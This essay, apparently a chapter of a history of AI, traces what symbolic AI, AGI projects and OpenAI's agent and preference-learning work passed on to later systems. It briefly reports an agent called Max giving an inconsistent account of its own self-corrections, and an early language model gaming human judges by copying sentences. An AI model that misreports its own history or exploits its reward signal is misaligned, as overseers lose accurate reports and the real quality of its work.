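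By 1995 the Cyc team had spent 100 person-years on the project and entered about a million statements. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc* (2025), puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 and seven minutes of work per rule. The system never reached the stage of learning by itself from ordinary text. In a 2023 paper, Lenat and a co-author wrote that people still checked each statement by hand before adding it.

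### Why others took over so little

Lenat's company, Cycorp, reused its own work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies by answering questions typed in English. Lenat said in 2019 that the job had needed about 120,000 new statements, but that 95% of the statements the system used in its answers were already in Cyc. Reuse on this scale is hard to find outside the company. Secrecy, the format of the knowledge and the rise of learned models all limited outside reuse, but at different times.

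Cycorp never released the full system, which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and Lenat's co-author on the 2023 paper, considers Cyc's biggest problem from an academic point of view. Even sympathetic colleagues could not try it. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram recalls that Lenat promised him access several times but never gave it, and eventually admitted to worrying that Wolfram would think Cyc was "bogus". As late as 2015, nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do.

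However, Cycorp gave away a small part of the system, called OpenCyc, from the early 2000s until 2017, and offered researchers a larger version under licence. Few people used either. This suggests that secrecy was not the only obstacle, though the evidence is imperfect because OpenCyc left out most of the system's knowledge.

Cyc's format also made it hard to reuse. To reuse one statement, a researcher also needs definitions of its terms, the context it belongs to and a program that can reason in Cyc's notation. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels down in a hierarchy, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right one for a simple statement. The notation could express almost anything, which made general reasoning with it very slow. Cycorp's engineers wrote over a thousand specialised reasoning programs, and in 2010 they switched off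 the most general one because the system ran faster without it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider problem in which knowledge written in one formalism stays locked into it. Still, Ken Forbus of Northwestern University told Marcus that his group had used Cyc's representations for decades.

Learned models had very little common sense in the 1990s, so they cannot explain why researchers ignored Cyc then. By the 2020s, they would have been a sufficient reason to ignore it. Wolfram suspects that language models could now generate many of the statements Lenat's staff entered by hand. Lenat had also written that statistics about words do not settle questions like which pen the box is in, but language models now answer such questions easily. This is evidence against Cyc's premise, whereas its secrecy and format were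 only problems with how Lenat carried it out. An open Cyc in a simpler format would probably have had more users in 2000, but language models would have replaced it for most purposes anyway.

Some of Cyc's ideas did spread beyond the project. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, traces widely used techniques for representing context and organising hierarchies to the project. Guha also helped to design RDF, a standard format for publishing facts on the web, so he could have carried Cyc's ideas into later systems. But people had been organising concepts into hierarchies long before Cyc began in 1984, so it is hard to tell how much those systems owe to it.

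### Two simpler resources

George Miller, a psychologist at Princeton, began WordNet in 1985, a year after Lenat began Cyc. WordNet is a dictionary for programs. It groups words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". For "pen" it lists a writing instrument, an enclosure for animals, a playpen, a prison and a female swan. It has no rule that would pick the right meaning for Bar-Hillel's sentence, but anyone could download it for free and start using it the same day.

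WordNet, which people wrote by hand in the symbolic tradition, later helped to bring neural networks back. Fei-Fei Li's team took ImageNet's categories from it, so the thousand kinds of object that AlexNet learned to recognise in 2012 were WordNet entries.

ConceptNet grew out of a project at MIT in which volunteers typed everyday facts into a website. It stores each fact as two concepts and a relation, for example that a knife is used for cutting. In 2019 other researchers used it to produce a benchmark of about 12,000 common-sense questions for language models. ConceptNet also includes part of OpenCyc, so a little of Lenat's work reached new users.

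Chaudhri and colleagues complain that this format is too limited for general knowledge. For instance, the fact about noses, hearts and surgeons doesn't fit naturally into two concepts and a relation. Cyc could express far more, but researchers mostly chose resources they could get and understand quickly.

### The 2025 proposal

The same paper, which followed a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers, proposes a new shared knowledge resource. Its authors, some of whom had worked on Cyc, want engineers to be able to install a body of human-checked knowledge as easily as any other software package.

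| | Cyc | The 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | mostly closed | open, under a permissive licence |
| Owner | a company | a non-profit foundation |
| Notation | one very expressive language | several, with ways of translating between them |
| Who writes it | mainly Cycorp's staff | volunteers and experts, with help from language models |
| Exceptions | statements tied to contexts | modules tied to contexts |
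| Testing | mostly private | public tests, some of them generated from Cyc |

Chaudhri and colleagues keep Cyc's aim and its idea of contexts, and they list OpenCyc's hierarchy of concepts among the materials they could start from. They also say they want an open licence to avoid the barriers that kept Cyc out of other systems. This is unusually clear evidence that they learned from Cyc. But the paper is only a plan, and choosing a better licence does not show that the proposed resource will work.

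Their case for hand-checked knowledge is convincing for tax calculations, where somebody has already written the rules and a user needs to see which ones the program applied. It is weaker where they argue that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic, a claim that was already out of date when they published. They also cite a survey in which 62% of AI researchers thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The survey measures opinion in the field, which was badly wrong about neural networks in 1975.

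### What Cyc's defenders say

Marcus calls Cyc neither a success nor a failure, and thinks it will look more important in hindsight. In his view, Lenat chose a problem that researchers still have to solve, even if they need a different method. Marcus adds that very few AI companies have stayed in business as long as Cycorp.

Cycorp's survival is good evidence that customers found it useful, but weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence, because the uses it made public look like ordinary expert systems and database searches. In 2023, Marcus supported the argument about common sense with a muddled answer from Google's chatbot of the time, and predicted that fixing one such error would leave others like it. Newer models still make mistakes, but far fewer of this kind, and nobody achieved that by entering the missing facts one at a time.

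Wolfram defends Cyc as "a magnificent experiment" which showed, at least, that logic alone is not enough to represent the world. This is probably the best case for Cyc, since somebody had to find out whether a large enough collection of hand-written rules would begin to learn for itself, and Lenat tried for almost forty years. But Cycorp kept most of the results private, which limited what other researchers could learn from them.

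### Search and constraints

The methods have a different history. In 1968 Nilsson and two colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute devised the search algorithm A* (pronounced "A star") for the robot Shakey. It finds the shortest route to a goal by always extending the route with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. Suppose that one route has covered 40 km with 50 km still to go in a straight line, and another has covered 30 km with 80 km to go. Their totals are 90 and 110, so A* extends the first one. If h never overestimates, and a straight line never does, then the first complete route that A* selects is certain to be the shortest. Work on Shakey ended in 1972, but programmers still use A* for route planning and video games. They only have to supply the map and the estimate, and need to know nothing about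 robots.

Constraint solvers have a similar origin. In 1972 David Waltz, a student at MIT, wrote a program that interpreted line drawings of toy blocks, the same kind of scene used in SHRDLU. Each line could represent several kinds of edge. The program ruled out every interpretation that did not fit the neighbouring lines, often leaving only one. Other researchers turned this into a general method for problems such as timetabling.

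A satisfiability solver handles constraints made of statements that are either true or false. Suppose a manager is planning Monday's shift:

- Ann or Ben must work.
- Ann and Ben cannot both work.
- If Ben works, Carl must work too.
- Carl is away.

Carl is away, so Ben cannot work, and therefore Ann must. This example needs no guessing. In a harder case, the solver guesses that a statement is true, follows the consequences, and undoes the guess if it reaches a contradiction. Logicians published this method in the early 1960s.

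One hundred statements have 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. This is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described, and it still makes some fairly small problems too hard for every solver. But since the mid-1990s solvers have recorded the cause of each contradiction as a new constraint, which stops them from repeating the same mistake elsewhere. They can now often solve practical problems with millions of statements, such as checking the design of a chip. The teams that build them use a common file format and compare their programs in regular competitions, and many publish their code. MiniSat, a solver of about 600 lines that two Swedish researchers released in 2003, became the starting point for many later ones.

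### What a proof checker does

John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, suggested in 1961 that computers could check mathematical proofs. In the early 1970s Robin Milner built a proof checker at Stanford's AI laboratory. He later developed a design in which only a small core of the program can declare something a theorem, so a mistake anywhere else cannot let a false proof through. Lean, the checker behind the results of 2026, has a similar core. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and it is open source.

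This is a complete theorem and proof in Lean:

`theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The part before `:=` is the statement. A and B are any two claims, such as "it is raining" and "it is cold", and h is a proof that both are true. The theorem is that B and A are then both true. The proof, after `:=`, takes the second half of h and then the first. Lean checks that the first item proves B and the second proves A. It would reject the proof if the halves were in the other order, because the first item would prove A where the statement requires B. Longer proofs consist of many steps like this one.

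The checker guarantees that the proof matches the statement, but a person still has to make sure that the statement is the intended one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easy it is to write the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might write it in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the claim would be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a statement but reject any attempted proof. Checking a statement usually takes much less work than checking a proof, but Buzzard adds that some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

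### Learned models that use these tools

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic program that derives everything it can from a geometric diagram. The symbolic program often cannot finish a proof because it needs a point or line that is not in the diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it helps to mark the middle of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. This produces two triangles with matching sides, so their angles match too. The language model adds such points and lines, and the symbolic program tries again. On 30 problems from mathematical olympiads, the symbolic program alone solved 14 and the combination solved 25.

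In AlphaProof, which followed in July 2024, a neural network proposes proof steps, Lean checks them, and the network trains on the proofs that succeed. DeepMind based the method on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, with Lean taking the place of the rules of Go. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, although AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them.

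The scale of computer-checked proofs then changed quickly. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, cites an earlier example, the proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack oranges. That project took Thomas Hales and a large team more than ten years, ending in 2014. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of copies of the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's theorem in 11 days. The proof runs to 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the result.

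Claude translated human work into a form that a machine can check, but did not discover the mathematics. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), it followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check without trusting Claude or Anthropic, as Buzzard did on a machine with 96 processor cores.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math did the same for a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks unchanged form what mathematicians call a group. Every finite group breaks down into "simple" ones, and the theorem lists all of these. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades in some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff and dozens of AI agents translated the proof into 43 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They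 found many small errors in the published work and 34 more notable problems. Where the problem was most serious, they proved the step another way, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

A week later the company released something closer to what Lenat had wanted, though only for mathematics. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a 16-million-line library based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. People and AI agents can import its definitions and theorems into new proofs.

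### Why these parts survived

The parts of symbolic AI that lasted have precise interfaces. People can use a route finder, a satisfiability solver or a proof checker knowing what to give it and what the answer means, without accepting any theory of intelligence. This is why a team working on neural networks could adopt the proof checker Lean without adopting the rest of symbolic AI. Cyc had no comparable interface, because each statement in it depended on so many others.

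Open code also helped but seems to have mattered less. Programmers could write A* from a one-page description, so they did not need the original code. OpenCyc was free to download, but few people used it. Openness matters most for something too large to rebuild, such as WordNet, Lean or a library of proofs.

The subject matter may explain part of the difference. A proof is either valid or not, and the shortest route can be calculated, but common sense is full of exceptions that nobody has managed to list. Lenat could have published his code, but he could not have made common sense exact. Language models avoid this problem because they don't rely on written rules, but for the same reason nobody can check their common sense the way Lean checks a proof.

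The surviving tools also do only part of what their inventors intended. Newell and Simon expected explicit rules both to find a solution and to show that it was correct. AlphaProof relies on a neural network for most of the search for a solution and uses symbolic rules to check it.

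## Projects that set out to build general intelligence: what they inherited and what they rebuilt

A proof checker is useful on its own, but a whole mind needs many parts that work together, and a part borrowed from elsewhere may not fit. Few AGI projects have started from the best system their predecessors left behind, as they all would if AI research were cumulative in the strongest sense. People and ideas have moved between these projects much more easily than software has.

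### Counting the projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice tried to list every project working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) drew on eleven earlier technical surveys, the field's journal and conference papers, and the web, and listed 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) added searches of a company database and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and listed 72. Most of the increase came from better searching, since 24 of the 39 projects new to the list had already been active in 2017.

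Both counts depend on generous rules. A project qualified as "active" if it had shown any sign of activity in the previous three years, such as an updated website. Both counts excluded groups that worked only on deep learning unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI, so they include OpenAI and DeepMind but leave out most of the field that produced their methods.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found that, in 2020, 33 of the 72 projects had published at least some of their AGI code and five offered it on request. They found no available code for the other 34. They did not record whether anyone else used the code, so we can't tell from their figures how many projects were built on a common base. The roughly ten links they describe between projects suggest that few were. Most of these links are a shared leader, a shared parent organisation or a collaboration. Only two clearly involve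 combining or reusing systems. SingularityNET, an online platform for AI programs, uses technology from a project called OpenCog, and two models of human thinking, ACT-R and Leabra, were once combined in a system called SAL. The projects added in the second survey had fewer links than those already on the list.

Twelve of the original 45 projects had stopped by 2020. One closed when its leaders retired, another closed when its leader left, and Microsoft bought and dissolved a third. Some of the people from these projects carried on elsewhere. Alexey Potapov, who had led AIDEUS, one of the twelve, later became a main designer of OpenCog's successor.

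### From Webmind to Hyperon

OpenCog belongs to the best-documented family of AGI systems. Ben Goertzel, who brought the term AGI into use, has led four of these systems since the late 1990s. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) give their own history of them in *OpenCog Hyperon*, largely through a talk Goertzel gave that year. Their account is good evidence of what they meant to keep and why, but weaker evidence of how well any of the systems worked.

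Goertzel started from the theory that a mind is a collection of patterns that recognise other patterns, in the world and in each other, and that keep changing and combining. In the early 1990s he wrote small programs based on this theory. They led to nothing practical, and he wondered whether the theory was wrong or the programs were too small. Webmind, begun in the late 1990s, was meant to settle this by running large numbers of pattern-recognising agents across the internet. The computers and networks of the time could not support this, and the company behind Webmind ran out of money in 2001.

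The next system, Novamente, kept the theory but reorganized the program. Webmind had visited one agent after another and let each do its own reasoning and learning. Novamente had a single central store of knowledge and ran one process after another over it. This suited ordinary computers, which keep memory and processor apart. Goertzel thinks Webmind's arrangement would have been better on a machine with many thousands of independent processors, so by his account he gave it up because of the hardware.

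The central store, called the Atomspace, has lasted longer than any other part. An ordinary network of facts links things in pairs, as in "Tom is a cat". A link in the Atomspace can also join several things at once or point to another link, so the Atomspace can hold "Mary believes that Tom is a cat", where what Mary believes is itself a link. It can also attach a number to show how sure the system is that Mary believes this.

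In 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente's code to the public as OpenCog. OpenCog thus reused earlier code directly, and outsiders built on it. One of them, Linas Vepstas, wrote a tool for finding patterns in the Atomspace, and the tool gradually grew into something like a programming language. But OpenCog was hard to use and did not scale well. When Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to Torch, a standard library for neural networks, OpenCog was so much slower than the networks that the combination was inefficient.

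From about 2020, several of the developers decided to rebuild almost everything, and called the result Hyperon.

| Change | Kept | Replaced | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind to Novamente, about 2001 | the theory of mind; the mix of logic, evolutionary learning and control of attention | independent agents spread over the internet | ordinary hardware suited a central store better |
| Novamente to OpenCog, 2008 | large parts of the code, including the Atomspace | private development | outsiders could contribute |
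| OpenCog to Hyperon, from about 2020 | the design of the Atomspace; the theory of how the parts should interact | most of the code, including Vepstas's tool in its old form | speed, scale and ease of use; newer mathematics |

Goertzel calls the theory in the last row cognitive synergy. When one way of learning gets stuck, the system should translate the problem into a form that another can work on. For instance, a robot that cannot use logic to work out how to open a jar might try movements in simulation, then turn the successful one back into a rule. This explains some of the rewriting. Parts that continually exchange problems and results need a common format, and a program somebody else wrote for another purpose is unlikely to use it.

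The Hyperon team also looked at existing databases before writing a new Atomspace. Potapov objected that these databases could store links to links only in a roundabout way, which slowed searching, and that none supported the kind of matching the team wanted. These objections are specific and technical, and they may well be right, but a team with a very unusual design can nearly always give reasons of this kind.

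### One more programming language

In the mid-1990s, after trying to design some languages for AGI, Goertzel decided that serious researchers should avoid doing so. He thought too many of them believed the right language would make the real work easy, and found thirty years later that they had spent their careers on programming languages. Hyperon is nevertheless built around MeTTa, a new language he helped create.

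MeTTa programs are stored in the Atomspace alongside the facts they work on. Suppose it holds three facts:

`(Sam is a frog)`
`(Tom is a cat)`
`(Sophia is a robot)`

A program can search for the pattern `($x is a robot)` and return the answer in the form `(I know $x the robot)`. The only matching fact is `(Sophia is a robot)`, so the answer is `(I know Sophia the robot)`. Because the search instruction is stored the same way as the facts, another program can find it, reason about it and rewrite it. Potapov argues that a system written in an ordinary language such as Python could not examine its own rules like this, and that older logical languages such as Prolog limit their users to one style of reasoning.

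Goertzel's defence is that his team, unlike the people he had warned against, had already built several systems and knew what it needed from a language. He has a point, since he learned this from his own experience. But the language has still taken considerable work. In November 2025 Sandra (2025), a newcomer to the project's forum, asked what the first official version of Hyperon contained, and the reply listed at least two versions of the Atomspace and three different programs for running MeTTa.

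### Hyperon in 2026

The ASI Alliance, a group of companies and foundations that Goertzel heads, had announced that version, Alpha 1, at a conference in Lisbon earlier that month. Goertzel said the Atomspace and MeTTa were now extremely fast, though there was "still work to be done". OpenCog describes its Python package for Hyperon as "pre-alpha", a programmers' term for software that is unfinished and likely to change.

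OmegaClaw is the first Hyperon product that ordinary people can talk to, Goertzel writes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*. It copies the basic plan of OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer, and adds the Atomspace as a memory. The tutorial *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* lists two logical reasoning engines that the language model can call on. One, Probabilistic Logic Networks, comes from Goertzel's own line of systems, and the other, Non-Axiomatic Logic, comes from Pei Wang, who once worked on Novamente. So OmegaClaw inherits from earlier AGI projects, but its conversational ability comes from ordinary language models that Goertzel's team did not build, and he describes the symbolic layer on top as thin.

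Goertzel reports that an OmegaClaw agent called Max found a gap in a mathematical paper on honesty that he had written with the help of other language models. Max objected that an agent cannot correct false beliefs about itself if it has no way of noticing them. As an example, it said it had once recorded seven beliefs about itself, five of which turned out to be exaggerated. Goertzel is impressed that Max could connect abstract mathematics to its own history. But Max first attributes all five discoveries to a colleague's questions, and later in the same conversation says the colleague caught two. Goertzel does not compare Max with the same language model without the Atomspace, so the story cannot show what Hyperon contributed.

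Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written after the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco, proposes a way to find out. The team would start with OmegaClaw, add one mechanism from its papers, test the new version against the old one under the same conditions, and keep the mechanism only if it helps. With three mechanisms X, Y and Z, the team would test each alone, each pair, all three, and none. If X and Y each add two points to a score but together add ten, the extra six come from their interaction, which is what cognitive synergy predicts.

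This would be a direct test of that theory after some 25 years of building on it. But when Goertzel and his colleagues discussed the plan, they realised that they did not yet have a set of tests to run. Goertzel also worries that mechanisms may show their full value only when many are present, as he has long argued about partial AGI systems. Still, he expects a good mechanism to improve at least some scores by itself.

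At the same conference, Goertzel met many people who were giving AI agents piles of research papers, including his, and telling them to turn everything into one AGI program. If agents become good at this, a team will be able to reuse an old idea without the old code, and rewriting code will take much less work than it did in 2008. Goertzel doubts that combining everything at once can work, because a component that runs in a small test usually needs a lot of adjustment before it works at full scale, and adjusting dozens of them together is hopeless.

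### Soar and ACT-R

Two older projects have stayed with one design for far longer. Both are cognitive architectures, meaning fixed designs for a whole mind, with memory, learning and reasoning parts that work together. *Thoughts on Architecture* (Rosenbloom, 2023) compares such a design to a building, and the mind's changing knowledge and skills to the furniture people move around inside it.

Paul Rosenbloom, John Laird and Allen Newell began Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. Newell had co-written the General Problem Solver, and Soar, like that program, searches through possible states and sets itself subgoals. It adds a way to learn from those subgoals, called chunking. Suppose a Soar program controlling a robot has to get out of a room with two doors and has no rule for choosing between them. It sets itself the subgoal of choosing, simulates going through each door,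 and finds that the left one leads outside. It then stores a new rule to take the left door whenever it is in that room and its goal is to get out, so next time it can choose without repeating the search.

ACT-R grew out of a theory of human memory that the psychologist John Anderson, also at Carnegie Mellon, developed in the 1970s. It is meant to match what people do, including their delays and mistakes. One of its equations gives the activation of a memory, which determines how quickly and reliably the program can recall it:

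B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

Each t is the time since one past use of the memory. If the program used a fact 4 seconds and 25 seconds ago, the sum is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and B is −0.36. If it used another fact only once, 100 seconds ago, B is ln 0.1, or −2.30, so that fact is harder to recall. Frequent and recent use both make a fact easier to recall, as they do in people. Soar's developers later adopted this equation for their own system's memory, a clear case of one architecture reusing an exact method from another.

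Both projects rewrote their software. Soar was first written in LISP, and in 1992 the team rewrote it in C, a faster language. Rosenbloom observes that researchers call two programs in different languages the same architecture because they mean a design that is separate from any one program. By that standard, Hyperon is less of a fresh start than its new code makes it seem. But an OpenCog programmer has to learn a new language to use Hyperon, while someone who learned Soar in 1985 would still recognise its rules and subgoals.

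Rosenbloom, one of Soar's builders, was not satisfied with its continuity and went on to develop another architecture, Sigma, which tries to get Soar's abilities from a small number of very general mechanisms based on probability. He counts this as part of more than forty years of exploration. He also admits that researchers still evaluate architectures largely by building new components and seeing how they interact, and that controlled experiments cover only a fraction of what they want to know. Speech recognition teams had a single error rate to compete on from the 1980s, but Soar's and ACT-R's developers never had a similar measure that forced them to settle which design was better.

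In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a long-standing developer of ACT-R, published a "standard model of the mind" that set out what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma had in common. It has a central working memory connected to perception, movement, a long-term memory for facts and another for skills. The system chooses one action in each cycle of about a twentieth of a second. They named the model after the standard model of particle physics, though its supporters now call it the Common Model of Cognition. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) adds thinking about one's own thinking, by letting working memory hold descriptions of what the system can do and is doing. This requires very little change to the rest of the design.

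The three architectures may agree because they have common ancestors, not because their designers independently reached the right answer. All three go back to Carnegie Mellon, and Rosenbloom helped to create two of them. Better support came in 2021, when Andrea Stocco and colleagues compared the model with brain scans of about 200 people and found that it described the flow of activity between brain regions better than several alternatives. But this is evidence about people, and it doesn't show that a machine needs the same parts or that these parts would be enough.

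### Old designs around new models

A language model on its own has no lasting memory of what it has done. When programmers began building agents from these models in 2022 and 2023, they had to decide what the agent should store, when it should look things up, and how it should choose its next action. Developers of cognitive architectures had worked on these questions for decades.

In their 2023 paper *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and two colleagues at Princeton connected language agents to cognitive architectures, drawing mainly on Soar. In their scheme, an agent has a working memory for the current task and three long-term memories: one for past events, one for facts, and one for skills. Some of its actions are external, such as clicking a button, and others are internal, such as reasoning or storing a memory. In each cycle, the agent proposes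 actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

When Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, works out how to make a pickaxe, it saves the successful program in a library for later use. This has much the same purpose as Soar's chunking, although Voyager's stored skills are ordinary computer code written by a language model.

The agents themselves mostly did not reuse earlier architectures. The Princeton group described Voyager and several other agents in terms of its scheme after other people had built them, and the builders had generally reached similar designs by trial and error. In 2025 Laird and two colleagues observed more broadly that different groups working on agents and older architectures keep arriving at the same patterns partly on their own. The Princeton paper has had a more direct influence since 2023. LangChain, a company that makes widely used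 software for building agents, adopted the paper's division of long-term memory and credits it. Programmers took over these distinctions without needing to install Soar.

A recent result suggests that the structure around a model can matter a great deal. The AGI Society reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The builders of Soar and ACT-R had insisted from the start on the need for a good working memory, though OpenAI could provide one without borrowing theirs.

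### OpenAI's Universe

OpenAI and DeepMind also said they aimed to build AGI, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had worked at Webmind, one of Goertzel's projects. Both companies bet early on that reinforcement learning, given enough varied practice, would produce general ability, and neither committed to a single design for a mind.

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform on which an AI agent could practise using a computer, with more than a thousand games, websites and applications. The agent received only the pixels on the screen and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. OpenAI hoped to train one agent that could use its experience to master an unfamiliar program quickly, and wrote that this would be a major step towards general intelligence. Within about two years OpenAI had dropped Universe and was referring users to a smaller platform for older video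 games.

One problem was that the programs ran in real time, so an agent could not practise faster than a person could play. The larger problem was that an agent with no knowledge of the world almost never earned a reward. Suppose that booking a flight takes six correct clicks in a row, with 20 places to click each time. An agent that clicks at random will succeed about once in 64 million attempts (20^6), and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. If something gave it a 70% chance of the right click each time, it would succeed in about 12% of its attempts (0.7^6), and reinforcement learning could then improve it.

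Language models supplied that better first guess, because their training text covered flights, dates and buttons labelled "Search". Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe, said in 2025 that the project had come far too early and that OpenAI should have built language models first. Yao, who had moved from Princeton to OpenAI, gave the same explanation that year.

OpenAI returned to the aim in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser on users' behalf. It again viewed the screen and operated a virtual mouse and keyboard, but it ran on a version of GPT-4o further trained with reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 72% for people. Newer models passed the human score in 2026.

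Operator therefore inherited Universe's aim and its way of connecting an agent to a computer, but there is no sign that it inherited the code. OpenAI and Stanford researchers had also written a collection of small web tasks for Universe, such as choosing a date or filling in a form. Others extended the collection, and it served as a benchmark for computer-using agents for years after Universe was gone.

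DeepMind made a similar change without the long gap. In 2024 it presented SIMA, an agent that followed instructions in everyday language in nine video games, again using the screen, keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2, presented in November 2025, was built around DeepMind's language model Gemini, which roughly doubled the success rate.

### Learning from human preferences

Work from the same period on learning from human preferences had a much smoother history. Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, tried to train programs on such goals by asking people which of two attempts they preferred. In their best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip.

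The method has three parts, which run side by side:

1. The robot tries various movements, and a person watches two short clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score R that agrees with these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the robot to get high scores from the reward model.

The second part uses a formula that statisticians had published in 1952. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

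P = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 73%. Training then moves the scores slightly further apart if the person chooses A, or closer together if the person chooses B. The robot needed about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. A person could not have judged every attempt, because the robot practised for far longer than anyone could watch. Other researchers had already taught programs from preferences, and the 2017 team cited them. Its advance was to reduce the human time required enough to make the method practical with deep neural networks.

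Two years later a team at OpenAI that included Christiano replaced the robot with the language model GPT-2. People now judged pieces of text instead of video clips, and the model produced words instead of movements. The first results were mixed. When the team trained the model to write summaries, it mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, which the judges accepted because the sentences were accurate. A 2020 project gave the judges more careful instructions and produced much better summaries.

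In early 2022 OpenAI applied the method to all kinds of requests. People preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used nearly the same procedure. By then several of the 2017 authors had left OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had co-founded Anthropic, which trained its own assistant from human preferences.

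Here the companies reused the method itself, and the papers document each link. A historian who grouped projects by what they produced would miss the connection between a backflipping robot and a chat assistant.

| | Aim | Method | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog to Hyperon | kept | theory and design of the memory kept | mostly rewritten |
| Soar, 1980s to now | kept | kept and extended | rewritten once in a new language, then extended |
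| Universe to Operator | kept | learning from nothing replaced; screen and mouse kept | no known reuse by OpenAI; others reused the web tasks |
| Robots to ChatGPT | kept | kept | new models and new human judgments |

### Loyalty to a design

Goertzel's group and the Soar and ACT-R teams each started with a view of what a mind must contain and have kept it through every change of software. OpenAI and DeepMind changed their views about the central mechanism and adopted whatever worked, often from outside. OpenAI got the transformer from Google, and the earlier methods behind it came mainly from people who were not trying to build AGI. In this respect, the companies inherited more from AI research as a whole than did the projects that first used the AGI label.

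The projects' resources differed too much to conclude simply that loyalty to a design was the mistake. The largest projects in the 2020 survey had over a hundred times as many staff as the smallest, and nobody has given Hyperon or Soar the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Hindsight also makes the companies' choices look better than they were. OpenAI's robotics team taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, but OpenAI closed the team around 2020 for lack of training data, and its work led to far less than the experiments with preferences did.

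Money explains only part of the difference. OpenAI's researchers could see within two years that Universe was not working, because its agents had to earn rewards in programs that other people had written. Developers of a cognitive architecture can spend decades improving the design by their own standards, and when a system disappoints, they can blame the parts they have not yet added. Adding a language model now makes it even harder to tell whether the design works, because OmegaClaw would hold a good conversation even if the theory behind Hyperon were wrong.

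## Whether failures were recorded and known mistakes avoided

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that published work often left unclear which parts of a system existed. A team that blames a disappointing system on the parts it hasn't added yet may be right, but other researchers need to know which parts those are. McDermott was then a young researcher at MIT, and his short, funny article appeared in the newsletter of SIGART, an AI interest group.

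### The program that nobody wrote

McDermott's main example is an invented researcher who has a good idea and writes a program, version I, based on it. The work takes far longer than expected and the program fails, because the problem needs more than one good idea. By then he has pages of notes on what is missing and how to supply it. Version I was exhausting and version II looks easy by comparison, so he writes his thesis about version II, as if he had built it by finding the faults in version I. Near the end, he admits that he has implemented only a preliminary version.

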